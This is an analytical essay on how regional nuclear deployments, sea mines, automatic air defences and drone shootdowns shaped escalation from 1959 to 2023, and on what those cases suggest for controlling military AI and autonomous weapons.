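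The decision to fire nuclear weapons formally belonged to the American president, but Dwight Eisenhower delegated some of that authority in advance. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes secret orders that allowed the US commander in Europe to respond with nuclear weapons, even to a purely conventional attack, if Soviet-bloc forces were overwhelming American troops in West Germany and the president was out of reach. Eisenhower tried to keep this authority narrow by restricting it to major attacks and a handful of senior officers. He thought that extending it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The authority lapsed as soon as the officers could reach the president or a successor.

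Physical control was looser than the orders implied. Norris and colleagues call the early arrangements for weapons assigned to allies "amazingly lax", and write that West German pilots on alert had virtual control of the bombs on their aircraft. From the 1960s to the early 1970s, the United States reserved 35 to 40 per cent of its nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces. These weapons gave allies a visible share in their own defence, but also put warheads close to people whom the president did not command.

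According to the University of Toronto's *Exercise Sidestep, 1959*, Canada's delegation at the exercise noted that NATO commands "more or less" took atomic weapons for granted. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, found that Soviet planners expected a European war to turn nuclear quickly because it regularly did so in NATO's exercises. In their own exercises, the Soviet Union and its allies crossed the nuclear threshold at the same point as NATO, usually within two days. Each side could take the other's exercises as confirmation that the conventional stage of a war would hardly matter.

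The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from January 1958 to December 1991. The Korea Economic Institute writes that Washington wanted to deter another attack and show the greatest possible commitment, although it knew that introducing new types of weapon would violate the 1953 armistice. The Federation of American Scientists' *A history of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in South Korea* (2005) puts the peak at about 950 warheads in 1967. The number fell to 540 by 1976, about 150 by 1985 and roughly 100 by 1991. A Pentagon review in the mid-1970s had found that storage sites in the Pacific were not secure enough and held more weapons than the war plans required.

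In 1974, four American jets armed with nuclear bombs stood at the end of a runway at Kunsan, on South Korea's west coast. The Federation thinks their targets were probably in China, 390 kilometres away. The same wing had other bombs for use against North Korea, so counting the warheads at the base would not have shown an observer which war they were for.

North Korea did not attempt a second invasion in those years, but it did attack American forces. It seized the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968 and shot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane in April 1969, killing all 31 people on board. Hundreds of nuclear warheads were in South Korea at the time. President Richard Nixon considered retaliating in 1969 but decided against it, and his restraint kept the conflict in the region. In 1958, some commanders had wanted to use nuclear weapons against China if communist forces blockaded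 the Taiwan Strait, but President Eisenhower also chose restraint and overruled them, the New York Sun reported.

### Locks on the warheads

When Kennedy took office, he worried that an ally might seize a nuclear weapon or that a disturbed soldier might fire one. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allied forces until there were plans for locks, as the National Security Archive recounts. Members of Congress worried that officers at the front might fire on their own initiative if a larger conventional force was about to overrun them, according to an Archive posting reprinted by OpEdNews.

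On 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered "permissive links" for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. These locks, later known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks: stopping one deranged person, meeting the legal requirement for American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought that the available equipment would help a great deal against a deranged individual and deter troops from unauthorised use. Protection against theft required a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, which engineers had yet to develop.

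Wiesner noted that any level of command, including the American officer guarding the weapon in the field, could keep the codes to the locks. In an emergency, the president could release the codes to that officer, and the weapon would at once be as ready as it was before the locks. The locks therefore let the government choose whether to delegate control, but the pressure to delegate would be greatest in a crisis.

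One weapon, the Davy Crockett, had no lock in the programme. This nuclear projectile weighed 34.5 kilograms and could explode with the force of up to 250 tons of TNT. Wiesner wrote that its small size and possible position near the front made it particularly difficult to equip with one. American forces kept it in South Korea from July 1962 to June 1968. It was also the kind of weapon that a retreating unit was most likely to lose or be tempted to fire.

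### The missile dispute of the 1980s and Able Archer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit all of Western Europe from Soviet territory but not most of the United States. West European governments feared that the United States would hesitate to risk its own cities in response to a nuclear attack limited to Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, and at the same time offered to negotiate limits.

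NATO wanted these missiles in the region partly to make a regional war harder to confine. If American missiles in West Germany could strike Soviet territory, the Soviet Union could not expect to fight a nuclear war in Europe without being hit itself. Soviet leaders concluded this too, but they also saw a threat of surprise attack. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles quotes the commander of Soviet missile defences, who called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". By the official American figure for its range, a Pershing II in West Germany could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officers did not trust the figure.

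In November 1983, shortly before the first Pershing II missiles became operational, NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Miles, in the exercise's fictional scenario, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen drew in Soviet troops, who then invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway before crossing into West Germany. NATO responded with chemical and then nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

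The strongest evidence of danger comes from Leonard Perroots, an American air force general who oversaw the exercise. His 1989 memo appears in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). Intercepted signals showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A press report in the Archive's collection adds that Soviet aircraft had not flown for a week when photographs taken on 9 November showed fully armed fighters on air-defence alert in East Germany. Perroots decided not to escalate, and later asked what might have happened if NATO had raised its own readiness. The Archive's blog, Unredacted (2017), reports that British intelligence officers had also noted an "unprecedented Soviet reaction" by March 1984.

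Miles, who used archives across the former Soviet bloc, concludes that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise hid an attack and never considered striking first. Miles found that RYaN, the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack, which many accounts describe as the source of the alarm, was still little more than a research project in 1983. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader during the exercise, had said in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one.

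The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since air units in East Germany and Poland could have loaded weapons as a precaution while leaders in Moscow did not expect an attack. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders, but it does not explain away the alert. In either case, Perroots was right not to order a matching alert, which would have given Soviet officers a real reason to worry. Part of the American record remains closed. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release a copy of the Perroots memo, according to the National Security Archive.

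The dispute ended with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Earlier proposals would have removed the missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. Japan objected, and crews could have moved the mobile SS-20s back towards Europe in a crisis. A global ban also made inspection easier, because any missile of a banned type was a violation wherever inspectors found it. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

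### Kargil and Nasr

In South Asia, the most important regional limit applied to conventional aircraft. In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Pakistan's government said the soldiers were local militants. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

India sent in its air force on 26 May but forbade pilots to cross the line. The order protected Pakistani supply bases and limited the directions from which pilots could attack targets on steep ridges. India lost two jets and a helicopter in the first three days, and more than 500 Indian soldiers died in the war. Pakistan agreed to withdraw in July, under American pressure, and the fighting stayed in one part of Kashmir.

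The Line of Control had most of the features that Schelling's theory requires. Both armies knew where it was, and India could show the world that it had kept to its own side. Foreign governments credited India for this restraint and blamed Pakistan, which helped India diplomatically. But India's infantry was slowly winning without air strikes across the line, so Kargil does not show what India would have done if it had been losing.

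At Kargil, Pakistan's nuclear arsenal probably made India more careful about crossing the Line of Control, but it may also have encouraged Pakistani generals to cross it first, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. India did not keep to that limit in later crises. Its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper, in February 2019, and strikes went well beyond Kashmir in the fighting of May 2025.

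Pakistan has since built a nuclear weapon specifically for a regional war. In April 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile with a range of 60 kilometres, later extended to 70. Pakistan presents the missile as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid, limited invasion by armoured forces. A Nasr strike might hit Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, which would be about as geographically confined as nuclear use can be.

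India's declared doctrine, published in 2003, threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere. If India carried out this threat, a single short-range missile could lead to the destruction of cities hundreds of kilometres away. Pakistan may doubt that India would retaliate this way, and India may doubt that Pakistan would fire on its own territory, yet each government's plan depends on the other believing its threat.

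The missile's short range also makes control harder. If a launcher stands 30 kilometres behind the border and an Indian column advances at 10 kilometres an hour, the crew has three hours before the column arrives, and less if aircraft find the launcher first. Pakistan says its National Command Authority, a body of political and military leaders, keeps control of all nuclear weapons. In a war, the authority would have to either send warheads and codes forward early or risk losing the launchers before they could fire, and outsiders do not know which it would choose.

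### Zones without nuclear weapons

Treaties now establish nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Members promise not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis gave Latin American governments a strong reason to sign the first of these treaties, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in Mexico in 1967. In a separate protocol, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the Tlatelolco treaty.

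Like a rule against any use of gas in war, a nuclear-weapon-free zone leaves no amounts to argue about, because a single warhead is a breach. International inspectors also check members' civilian nuclear material, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide. The limit is weaker at sea. The South Pacific treaty lets each member decide whether to admit ships that may carry nuclear weapons, and New Zealand refuses them while Australia does not. A zone also cannot stop missiles launched from outside it.

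It is hard to tell how much nuclear-weapon-free zones have contributed to peace, because states mostly created them where no nuclear power had much reason to station weapons. Kazakhstan is an exception, since it inherited more than 1,000 Soviet warheads in 1991. But it had sent them to Russia by 1995 and signed the Central Asian treaty only in 2006, so the treaty made the removal harder to reverse but did not cause it. Korea and Kashmir, where a zone would reduce the danger most, have none.

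### Deterrence, local commanders and missing wars

Supporters of regional nuclear weapons argue that the weapons tied allies together and prevented wars. Good evidence supports the first claim. Allies could see the weapons, train with some of them and take part in planning, and West Germany never built its own bomb. But the weapons did not fully reassure South Korea, which had hundreds of American warheads on its soil. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s because it feared that American troops would leave.

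The evidence on deterrence is much weaker. *A Nuclear Policy Debacle by the ROK-U.S. Alliance*, from South Korea's Asan Institute, argues that the weapons restrained North Korea's nuclear ambitions and that withdrawing them in 1991 was a mistake. Kristensen replies in *Nuclear Hiccup in South Korea* that conventional forces, long-range bombers and ballistic missiles can protect the country without them. South Korea avoided a general war during the 33 years the weapons were there and has avoided one in the 35 years since. That favours Kristensen on preventing an invasion, but it is weaker evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme, which began before the weapons left but did not produce a test until 2006.

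Bringing the weapons back could also affect other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Redeploying U.S. Nuclear Weapons to South Korea* (2017) says China would probably see the move as provocative and might enlarge its arsenal. The Heritage Foundation (2025), an American think tank that supports such a deployment, points out that the United States has few tactical weapons. A nuclear crisis in one theatre would leave fewer of them for the others. Stationing weapons in one region can therefore affect the balance elsewhere, because planners cannot count on the same weapons in two places.

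Regional deployments in Cuba and Europe almost certainly gave local commanders the means to start a larger war, but it is less clear whether those commanders were likely to use them. No officer is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority. The clearest act of disobedience, the attack on the U-2 over Cuba, involved a conventional missile, and men who handled nuclear weapons may have been more careful because the weapons were nuclear.

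The historical record is biased in more than one direction. Historians may underestimate the value of stationed nuclear weapons because a deterred invasion leaves no invasion to study, and they may underestimate the danger if commanders came close to firing and nobody wrote it down. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 kept their story secret for more than thirty years. Had their nuclear torpedo started a nuclear war, there might be no archives or historians, so the surviving record necessarily comes from a world in which the restraints held. Governments also chose to station weapons where war already seemed likely, so a simple comparison with calmer regions is misleading.

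Years without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear use in Korea had been 2 per cent in each of the 33 years, the chance of no use throughout would still have been 51 per cent. With so little evidence, assessments of the risk depend heavily on single episodes. Miles observes that there are so few comparable cases that a new view of one changes the picture of all of them.

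### What carries over to AI

The Cuban U-2 incident is the closest parallel to the use of a regional AI system, since it involved a conventional weapon, a standing order and a decision that took minutes. A machine might have done better than the two generals at one point, because it would not have lost patience after an hour. If it had been programmed to fire only at attacking aircraft, it would also have let a lone reconnaissance plane pass, provided that it classified the plane correctly.

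An autonomous system would probably have handled the B-59 incident worse than the crew did. The captain took the shells and searchlights for an attack, but a delay on the stairway and a colleague's second look corrected his mistake within minutes. Software that made the same mistake could have responded before anyone reached the conning tower. The Soviet government had put several officers between an angry captain and the torpedo, and designers would have to deliberately build a similar delay into an autonomous craft.

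Arms control transfers less well to military AI. Inspectors could count INF missiles, saw them apart and watch the factories that had made them, but they could not count copies of a targeting model, and a government that deleted the model in one theatre could reload it within minutes. The SS-20's mobility was one reason for preferring a global ban to a European one. That reason applies even more strongly to software, which is far easier to move, but a global ban on software would be much harder to verify than the INF Treaty was. Inspectors could more easily verify limits on hardware, such as launchers, armed boats or the range of their missiles.

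A lock can still help where software controls a weapon. An autonomous boat could carry a missile that will not fire until a distant headquarters sends a code, and the government could decide for each theatre who holds the code. As with the warheads of 1962, commanders would ask for the codes when a crisis began. Small, cheap drones near the front would probably be exempt, as the Davy Crockett was, because a lock adds cost and jamming may block the code. A lock on the missile would not limit a decision-support system's influence on the people who would send the code.

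Nuclear weapons differ from military AI most in the fear they cause. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and leaders in Washington, Moscow, Delhi and Islamabad knew that one could lead to the destruction of their own cities. This gave them a reason not to retaliate for a pilot's death, or to keep aircraft behind a line. A strike by an autonomous boat can look exactly like a strike by a crewed one, and it doesn't cross a threshold that governments have learned over decades to fear. Leaders would be less afraid to respond, and a series of such strikes could build up into a war before anyone noticed that the accepted limits on fighting had changed.

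## The historical record: mines, automatic air defences and drones

Sea mines, automatic air defences and drones are less feared than nuclear weapons, but they resemble military AI more closely because they fire by themselves or carry no crew. They have damaged neutral ships, destroyed an airliner and killed pilots on their own side. Some of these incidents led to battles, and others to little more than a protest.

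### The 1907 rules on mines

A contact mine is about the simplest autonomous weapon. A navy chooses where to put it, and it explodes when any hull touches it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid mines off the coast of neutral China, and some broke loose and drifted. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed at least 500 Chinese civilians.

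The conference adopted a convention, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. A floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose. States at war must warn shipowners of mined areas as soon as military needs permit, and must do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends. The one-hour limit is stricter than the UN draft on autonomous weapons, which gives no figure for time or area.

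The convention has large gaps. Mining an enemy's port is illegal only if the sole purpose is to stop merchant ships, so a navy can avoid the ban by naming another purpose. The rules apply only if every state in the war has joined the convention. A legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, finds that they have never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although they have influenced customary law. The rules also cover only mines that explode on contact, while many later mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. A rule on AI weapons that names a particular technique could become outdated in the same way, whereas a requirement that a weapon become harmless after an hour would make sense for any technology.

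### Haiphong, 1972

In the spring of 1972 about 140,000 North Vietnamese troops invaded South Vietnam. Most of North Vietnam's imported war material and all its fuel came through the port of Haiphong, much of it on Soviet ships. American admirals had wanted to mine the port since 1965, and President Nixon now agreed.

On the morning of 9 May, nine aircraft dropped 36 mines in the approaches to Haiphong. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Easter Offensive* (2022) reports that the Navy timed the drop to the minute to coincide with a televised speech by Nixon, and set the mines to stay inactive for 72 hours. In the speech, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Nixon gave foreign ships "three daylight periods" to leave and said the mining was not directed against any other country. An American plan for the operation, in the National Security Archive's collection,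 included the same delay so that ships from third countries could leave.

One British and four Soviet ships left Haiphong. Another 27 ships from communist countries stayed there for the rest of the year, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. Time's *Nixon at the Brink over Viet Nam* reported that no Soviet vessel had tried to cross the minefield by the end of the first week.

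Once the mines were active, a Soviet ship could hit one only if its captain chose to sail, and Moscow could prevent that by telling its ships to stay put. Schelling had described such threats, which leave the opponent the last clear chance to avoid a disaster. Weapons that people aimed did more harm to Soviet crews than the mines did. In April, Moscow complained that American air raids on Haiphong had damaged Soviet ships and caused casualties aboard (Office of the Historian, *Note From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*). A press report quotes Pentagon sources who thought that American forces had probably hit a Soviet freighter by accident while laying the mines (reposted by The Battle of Kontum, *Friday, May 12, 1972*, 1972).

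Time reported that Moscow's only formal response to the mining was a statement calling it "a dangerous and slippery road". On 12 May Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, put the chance that Moscow would go ahead with a planned summit at only slightly better than even, according to a transcript from the Office of the Historian. The summit opened ten days later, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement there.

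The warning and the delay probably made the mines easier for Moscow to tolerate, but Soviet leaders also had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel. The State Department's *U.S. Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985) cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet defector, who wrote that the leaders were too committed to the summit to seriously consider cancelling it. They wanted limits on nuclear arms and worried about Nixon's new relations with China. A Soviet government with less to gain might have sent minesweepers.

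On 4 August 1972, American aircrews saw about two dozen of the mines explode within half a minute near Hon La, with no ship near them. The Navy concluded that a solar storm had very probably set off their magnetic sensors. The fault could have sunk several ships in a busy channel, but it had no serious consequences because the warning had already stopped most traffic.

The peace agreement of January 1973 required the United States to clear the mines, which took from February to July. Washington suspended the work for two months because it thought Hanoi was breaking other terms. The United States could therefore still use the mines to put pressure on Hanoi after the fighting they were meant to influence had stopped.

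### USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, 1988

Iran secretly laid mines in the Persian Gulf during its war with Iraq, and denied doing so. *No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, counts 283 Iraqi and 168 Iranian attacks on merchant ships by the end of 1987, with 116 merchant sailors dead. The first ship to strike an Iranian mine was a tanker under the Soviet flag. In August 1987 ships hit mines off Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, so the mining had spread beyond the Gulf.

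Kuwait had asked foreign powers to protect its tankers. The United States put 11 of them under the American flag so that its navy could legally escort them, assuming that Iran would not dare to attack. On 24 July 1987, a tanker in the first convoy struck a mine. Its warship escorts then followed it into Kuwait, apparently so that the much larger ship would shield them from other mines.

On 14 April 1988 a lookout on the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* saw three mines ahead. The captain tried to back the ship out along its wake, but it struck another mine, which broke its keel. Nobody died, but ten sailors had to be evacuated. Cox writes that an Iranian cargo ship had laid the minefield the night before, but that nobody knows whether Iran was aiming at the *Roberts*.

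Four days later the United States responded with Operation Praying Mantis, its largest surface battle since the Second World War. American forces warned the crews of two Iranian oil platforms to leave within 20 minutes, then attacked the platforms. Iranian ships then came out to fight. By evening American forces had sunk a frigate and a missile boat, killing at least 60 Iranian sailors, and crippled a second frigate. Two Americans died in a helicopter crash.

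The battle also put several other countries at risk. American forces at first mistook a Soviet destroyer for an Iranian frigate and an Emirati patrol boat for an Iranian speedboat, but corrected both errors before firing. Iranian speedboats attacked two vessels and an oil rig under American, Hong Kong and Panamanian flags. Washington ordered its forces to de-escalate during the day, but Iran did not know this and kept sending ships.

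The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, limited the battle by accepting advice to cease fire when the second frigate was burning and helpless. Washington's silence about a suspected missile attack may also have helped. Some American sailors were sure that Iran had fired Silkworm missiles at them from its own coast, which Washington had said would bring a much stronger response. An investigation found that Iran had not, and Washington never publicly accused it of doing so. As with the Soviet pilots in Korea, a public accusation would have created pressure to carry out the threat.

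The United States based its response on circumstantial evidence, mainly other mines in the area with Iranian serial numbers. In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice later found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine that hit the *Roberts* inconclusive, and noted that both Iran and Iraq had mined the Gulf. The four days between the explosion and the battle gave leaders time to choose targets, but not to produce proof that would satisfy a court.

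### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, has a mode in which it can fire automatically, but here the crew identified the target and the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

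The crew made several mistakes in a few minutes. An operator picked up a military identification signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer responsible for air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft used both kinds. A sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. Rogers then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

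The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that, according to recorded data, the airliner was flying more slowly than the crew believed and was climbing, not descending. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says that the nearby frigate *Sides* identified the airliner as non-hostile seconds before the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the Navy's investigation found Aegis had been "working exceptionally well", though its displays could have been clearer.

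Aegis had the correct data but did not make it obvious to a crew in its first battle that their reports contradicted it. Software that compared the altitude readings with the crew's reports might have prevented the attack. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, said the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without the false signal. A machine that applied the same assumption could also have fired.

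American captains also had a recent reason not to wait. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at an unidentified radar contact that turned out to be the American frigate *Stark*. The missiles killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. The Navy reprimanded the captain and another officer, and both left the service early.

Iran did not respond to the loss of the airliner with a major attack on American forces. About two weeks later, it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq. Cox argues that the disaster contributed significantly to ending the war. But Iran was already losing on land, so its restraint may reflect its military position more than how governments usually react to such an error.

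### Patriot errors in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries protected coalition troops from ballistic missiles. A Patriot battery can detect and classify a target, and in automatic mode it can fire unless an operator stops it. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

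A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications that would have told it more about the surrounding air traffic. Its crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack. The software misclassified the aircraft, but people had written its criteria, deployed the battery without proper communications and trained the crew to trust the system.

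On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The battery's system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, not intending to fire, but they were in automatic mode and fired at once. People aboard the *Vincennes* had misread accurate data, whereas at Karbala the system supplied a false target and people gave an order without realising that it would cause the launchers to fire.

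The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, later noted that about 60 Patriot units had operated under the paths of some 41,000 coalition flights, which gave them millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Over two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two errors on average. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Neither shootdown widened the war, but this is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. The first jet belonged to an American ally and the second to the United States, so neither government had reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Ordinary airliners were not flying over the battlefield. If a Patriot battery shot down a neutral country's aircraft in a tense region, the conflict would be much harder to contain.

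### Sentry guns in Korea

South Korean companies have built sentry guns for the demilitarised zone, a strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Samsung's SGR-A1 combines cameras and heat sensors with a machine gun, and can demand a password from an approaching person. The South Korean army began a trial at a guard post in 2010. Some accounts describe a mode in which the gun can fire by itself, but Samsung said that a person had to approve each shot. DoDAAM, another manufacturer, told the BBC that its gun could originally fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards.

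A gun that stays at one post covers the same ground every day, so its owner can test it there and mark its field of fire. Civilians can enter only a few parts of the zone, so few are exposed, although the gun might shoot a defector or a soldier who wants to surrender. There is no public report of one of these guns killing anyone. Their fixed position could be the reason, but so could human approval, the small number of guns or the rarity of crossings.

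A weapon in a fixed position can still lead to a crisis. In August 2015, mines in the same strip maimed two soldiers near a South Korean guard post. South Korea accused the North of planting the mines secretly and resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border. The two sides exchanged artillery fire before talks ended the crisis. The North expressed regret for the injuries without admitting that it had laid the mines.

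### Drones shot down or forced down

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace from Syria. Lin-Greenberg recounts that Russia ignored the incident in public and took no visible action. In November Turkish fighters shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber that Turkey said had also crossed the border. Rebels in Syria killed one of its two crew members as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, moving advanced air defences there and imposing trade sanctions on Turkey. It did not attack Turkey, a NATO member, and kept its military retaliation inside Syria.

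On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which Washington denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them shortly before they were due to begin. He said they might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead, and added sanctions. The American aviation regulator also barred US airlines from nearby airspace.

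On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over international waters in the Black Sea. The US military said that the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and that one of them hit its propeller, after which its operators brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said that the drone had entered an area it had closed for its war in Ukraine. Washington released video from the drone two days later, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone. American surveillance flights continued, but reportedly further from Crimea, so Russia pushed them back somewhat without drawing a military response.

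People decided to shoot at or harass each of these drones, and none of the three had fired on its own. The incidents are evidence of how governments respond to losing a machine, but not of how they would respond if one attacked them.

### Fixed and announced weapons compared with mobile ones

Only the Iranian mines in the Gulf led to a battle with an outside power. The mines at Haiphong were also designed to stay in place, so lack of movement cannot explain the difference. The United States announced its mines, delayed their activation and put them at the entrances to enemy ports, whereas Iran hid its mines on routes that neutral ships used every day. The American announcement let ships keep clear and showed who had laid the mines. If a ship had hit one, the Soviet Union would not have had to wonder whether the United States was preparing a campaign of secret attacks.

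The political circumstances also differed. Moscow wanted better relations with Washington in 1972, while the United States already had a fleet in the Gulf and a long quarrel with Iran in 1988. Two minefields are too few to separate the effect of these circumstances from the effect of a warning. Neither case isolates the value of making a mine harmless after a set time. The mines that drifted along China's coast show that such a mechanism could save civilians, but they provide little evidence about whether it would prevent escalation.

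Announcing a weapon also suits only some tasks. The Haiphong mines closed the port most effectively when ships stayed away from them. A drone that hunts missile launchers would lose much of its value if its owner published where and when it was active, because the launchers would move. Governments are therefore more likely to accept a rule requiring warnings for weapons that guard an area than for weapons that search it.

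Mobile systems appear harder to use safely than fixed ones, though the comparison is rough. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had to identify unfamiliar traffic in new places. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said the unit had recently moved and its crew had not realigned the radar. However, all these systems operated under busy skies during wars or crises, while the Korean guns faced a nearly empty strip of land. Traffic may explain more of the difference than movement does, and a fixed gun beside a busy road could be very dangerous.

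### Losses with and without a crew

The World, an American news programme, describes the two Turkish shootdowns of 2015 as a grim "A-B test", but warns that real crises are poor places to test a theory. The drone and the bomber differed in more than whether they carried a crew. The bomber was more valuable, and two Russians died in the episode. Turkey also shot it down second, after repeated warnings to Moscow, so Russian leaders may have reacted to a pattern. Moscow could also stay silent about a small drone whose ownership was in doubt, but not about a bomber whose crew had appeared on video.

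The Gulf cases weaken any simple rule linking retaliation to crew deaths. When an Iraqi pilot killed 37 Americans aboard the *Stark*, the United States accepted Iraq's apology. Less than a year later, it sank two Iranian ships after a mine strike that killed nobody. Iraq was at war with Iran, which Washington opposed, and said its attack was an accident. Iran denied laying mines. The relationship between the governments seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths.

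An incident over the Black Sea suggests that endangering a crewed aircraft may not provoke a strong response if everyone survives. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane with about 30 people on board. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction and resumed its flights with fighter escorts. The BBC later reported that the Russian pilot had meant to shoot the plane down. Britain would have found it much harder to accept Russia's explanation if the missile had hit.

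Trump's remarks in 2019 are the most direct evidence that the lack of a crew can affect a decision. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in the drone. But he had first approved a strike, which came within minutes of going ahead. He also wanted to avoid another war in the Middle East and could have found other reasons to hold back.

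Attackers also choose their targets deliberately. An Iranian commander said that an American plane with 35 people on board had been flying near the Global Hawk, and that Iran had decided not to shoot at it. If that is true, the drone's presence let Iran use force when it would not have fired on the crewed plane. The loss of a drone may be less likely to start a wider war than the loss of a crewed aircraft, but drone losses may also happen more often. The public record cannot show which effect is larger, because it includes the drones that governments shot at but seldom the crewed aircraft that they decided to leave alone.

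## Wargames and experiments with people

The two aircraft that Turkey shot down in 2015 differed in much more than whether they carried a crew. In a wargame, a researcher can change only whether an aircraft has a crew. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that explore a new problem from games that researchers repeat in order to draw inferences. Both kinds exist for military AI, but a game played only once cannot show what caused its outcome.

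### A downed drone and a downed crew

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes running seven games in autumn 2017 with 28 players who had military experience. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to an attack. The fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally with which Katunia had a border dispute, and the wreckage had landed in Katunia. Four teams, assigned at random, learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

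None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35. The games are fairly good evidence that a crew matters, but seven teams are too few to show how much.

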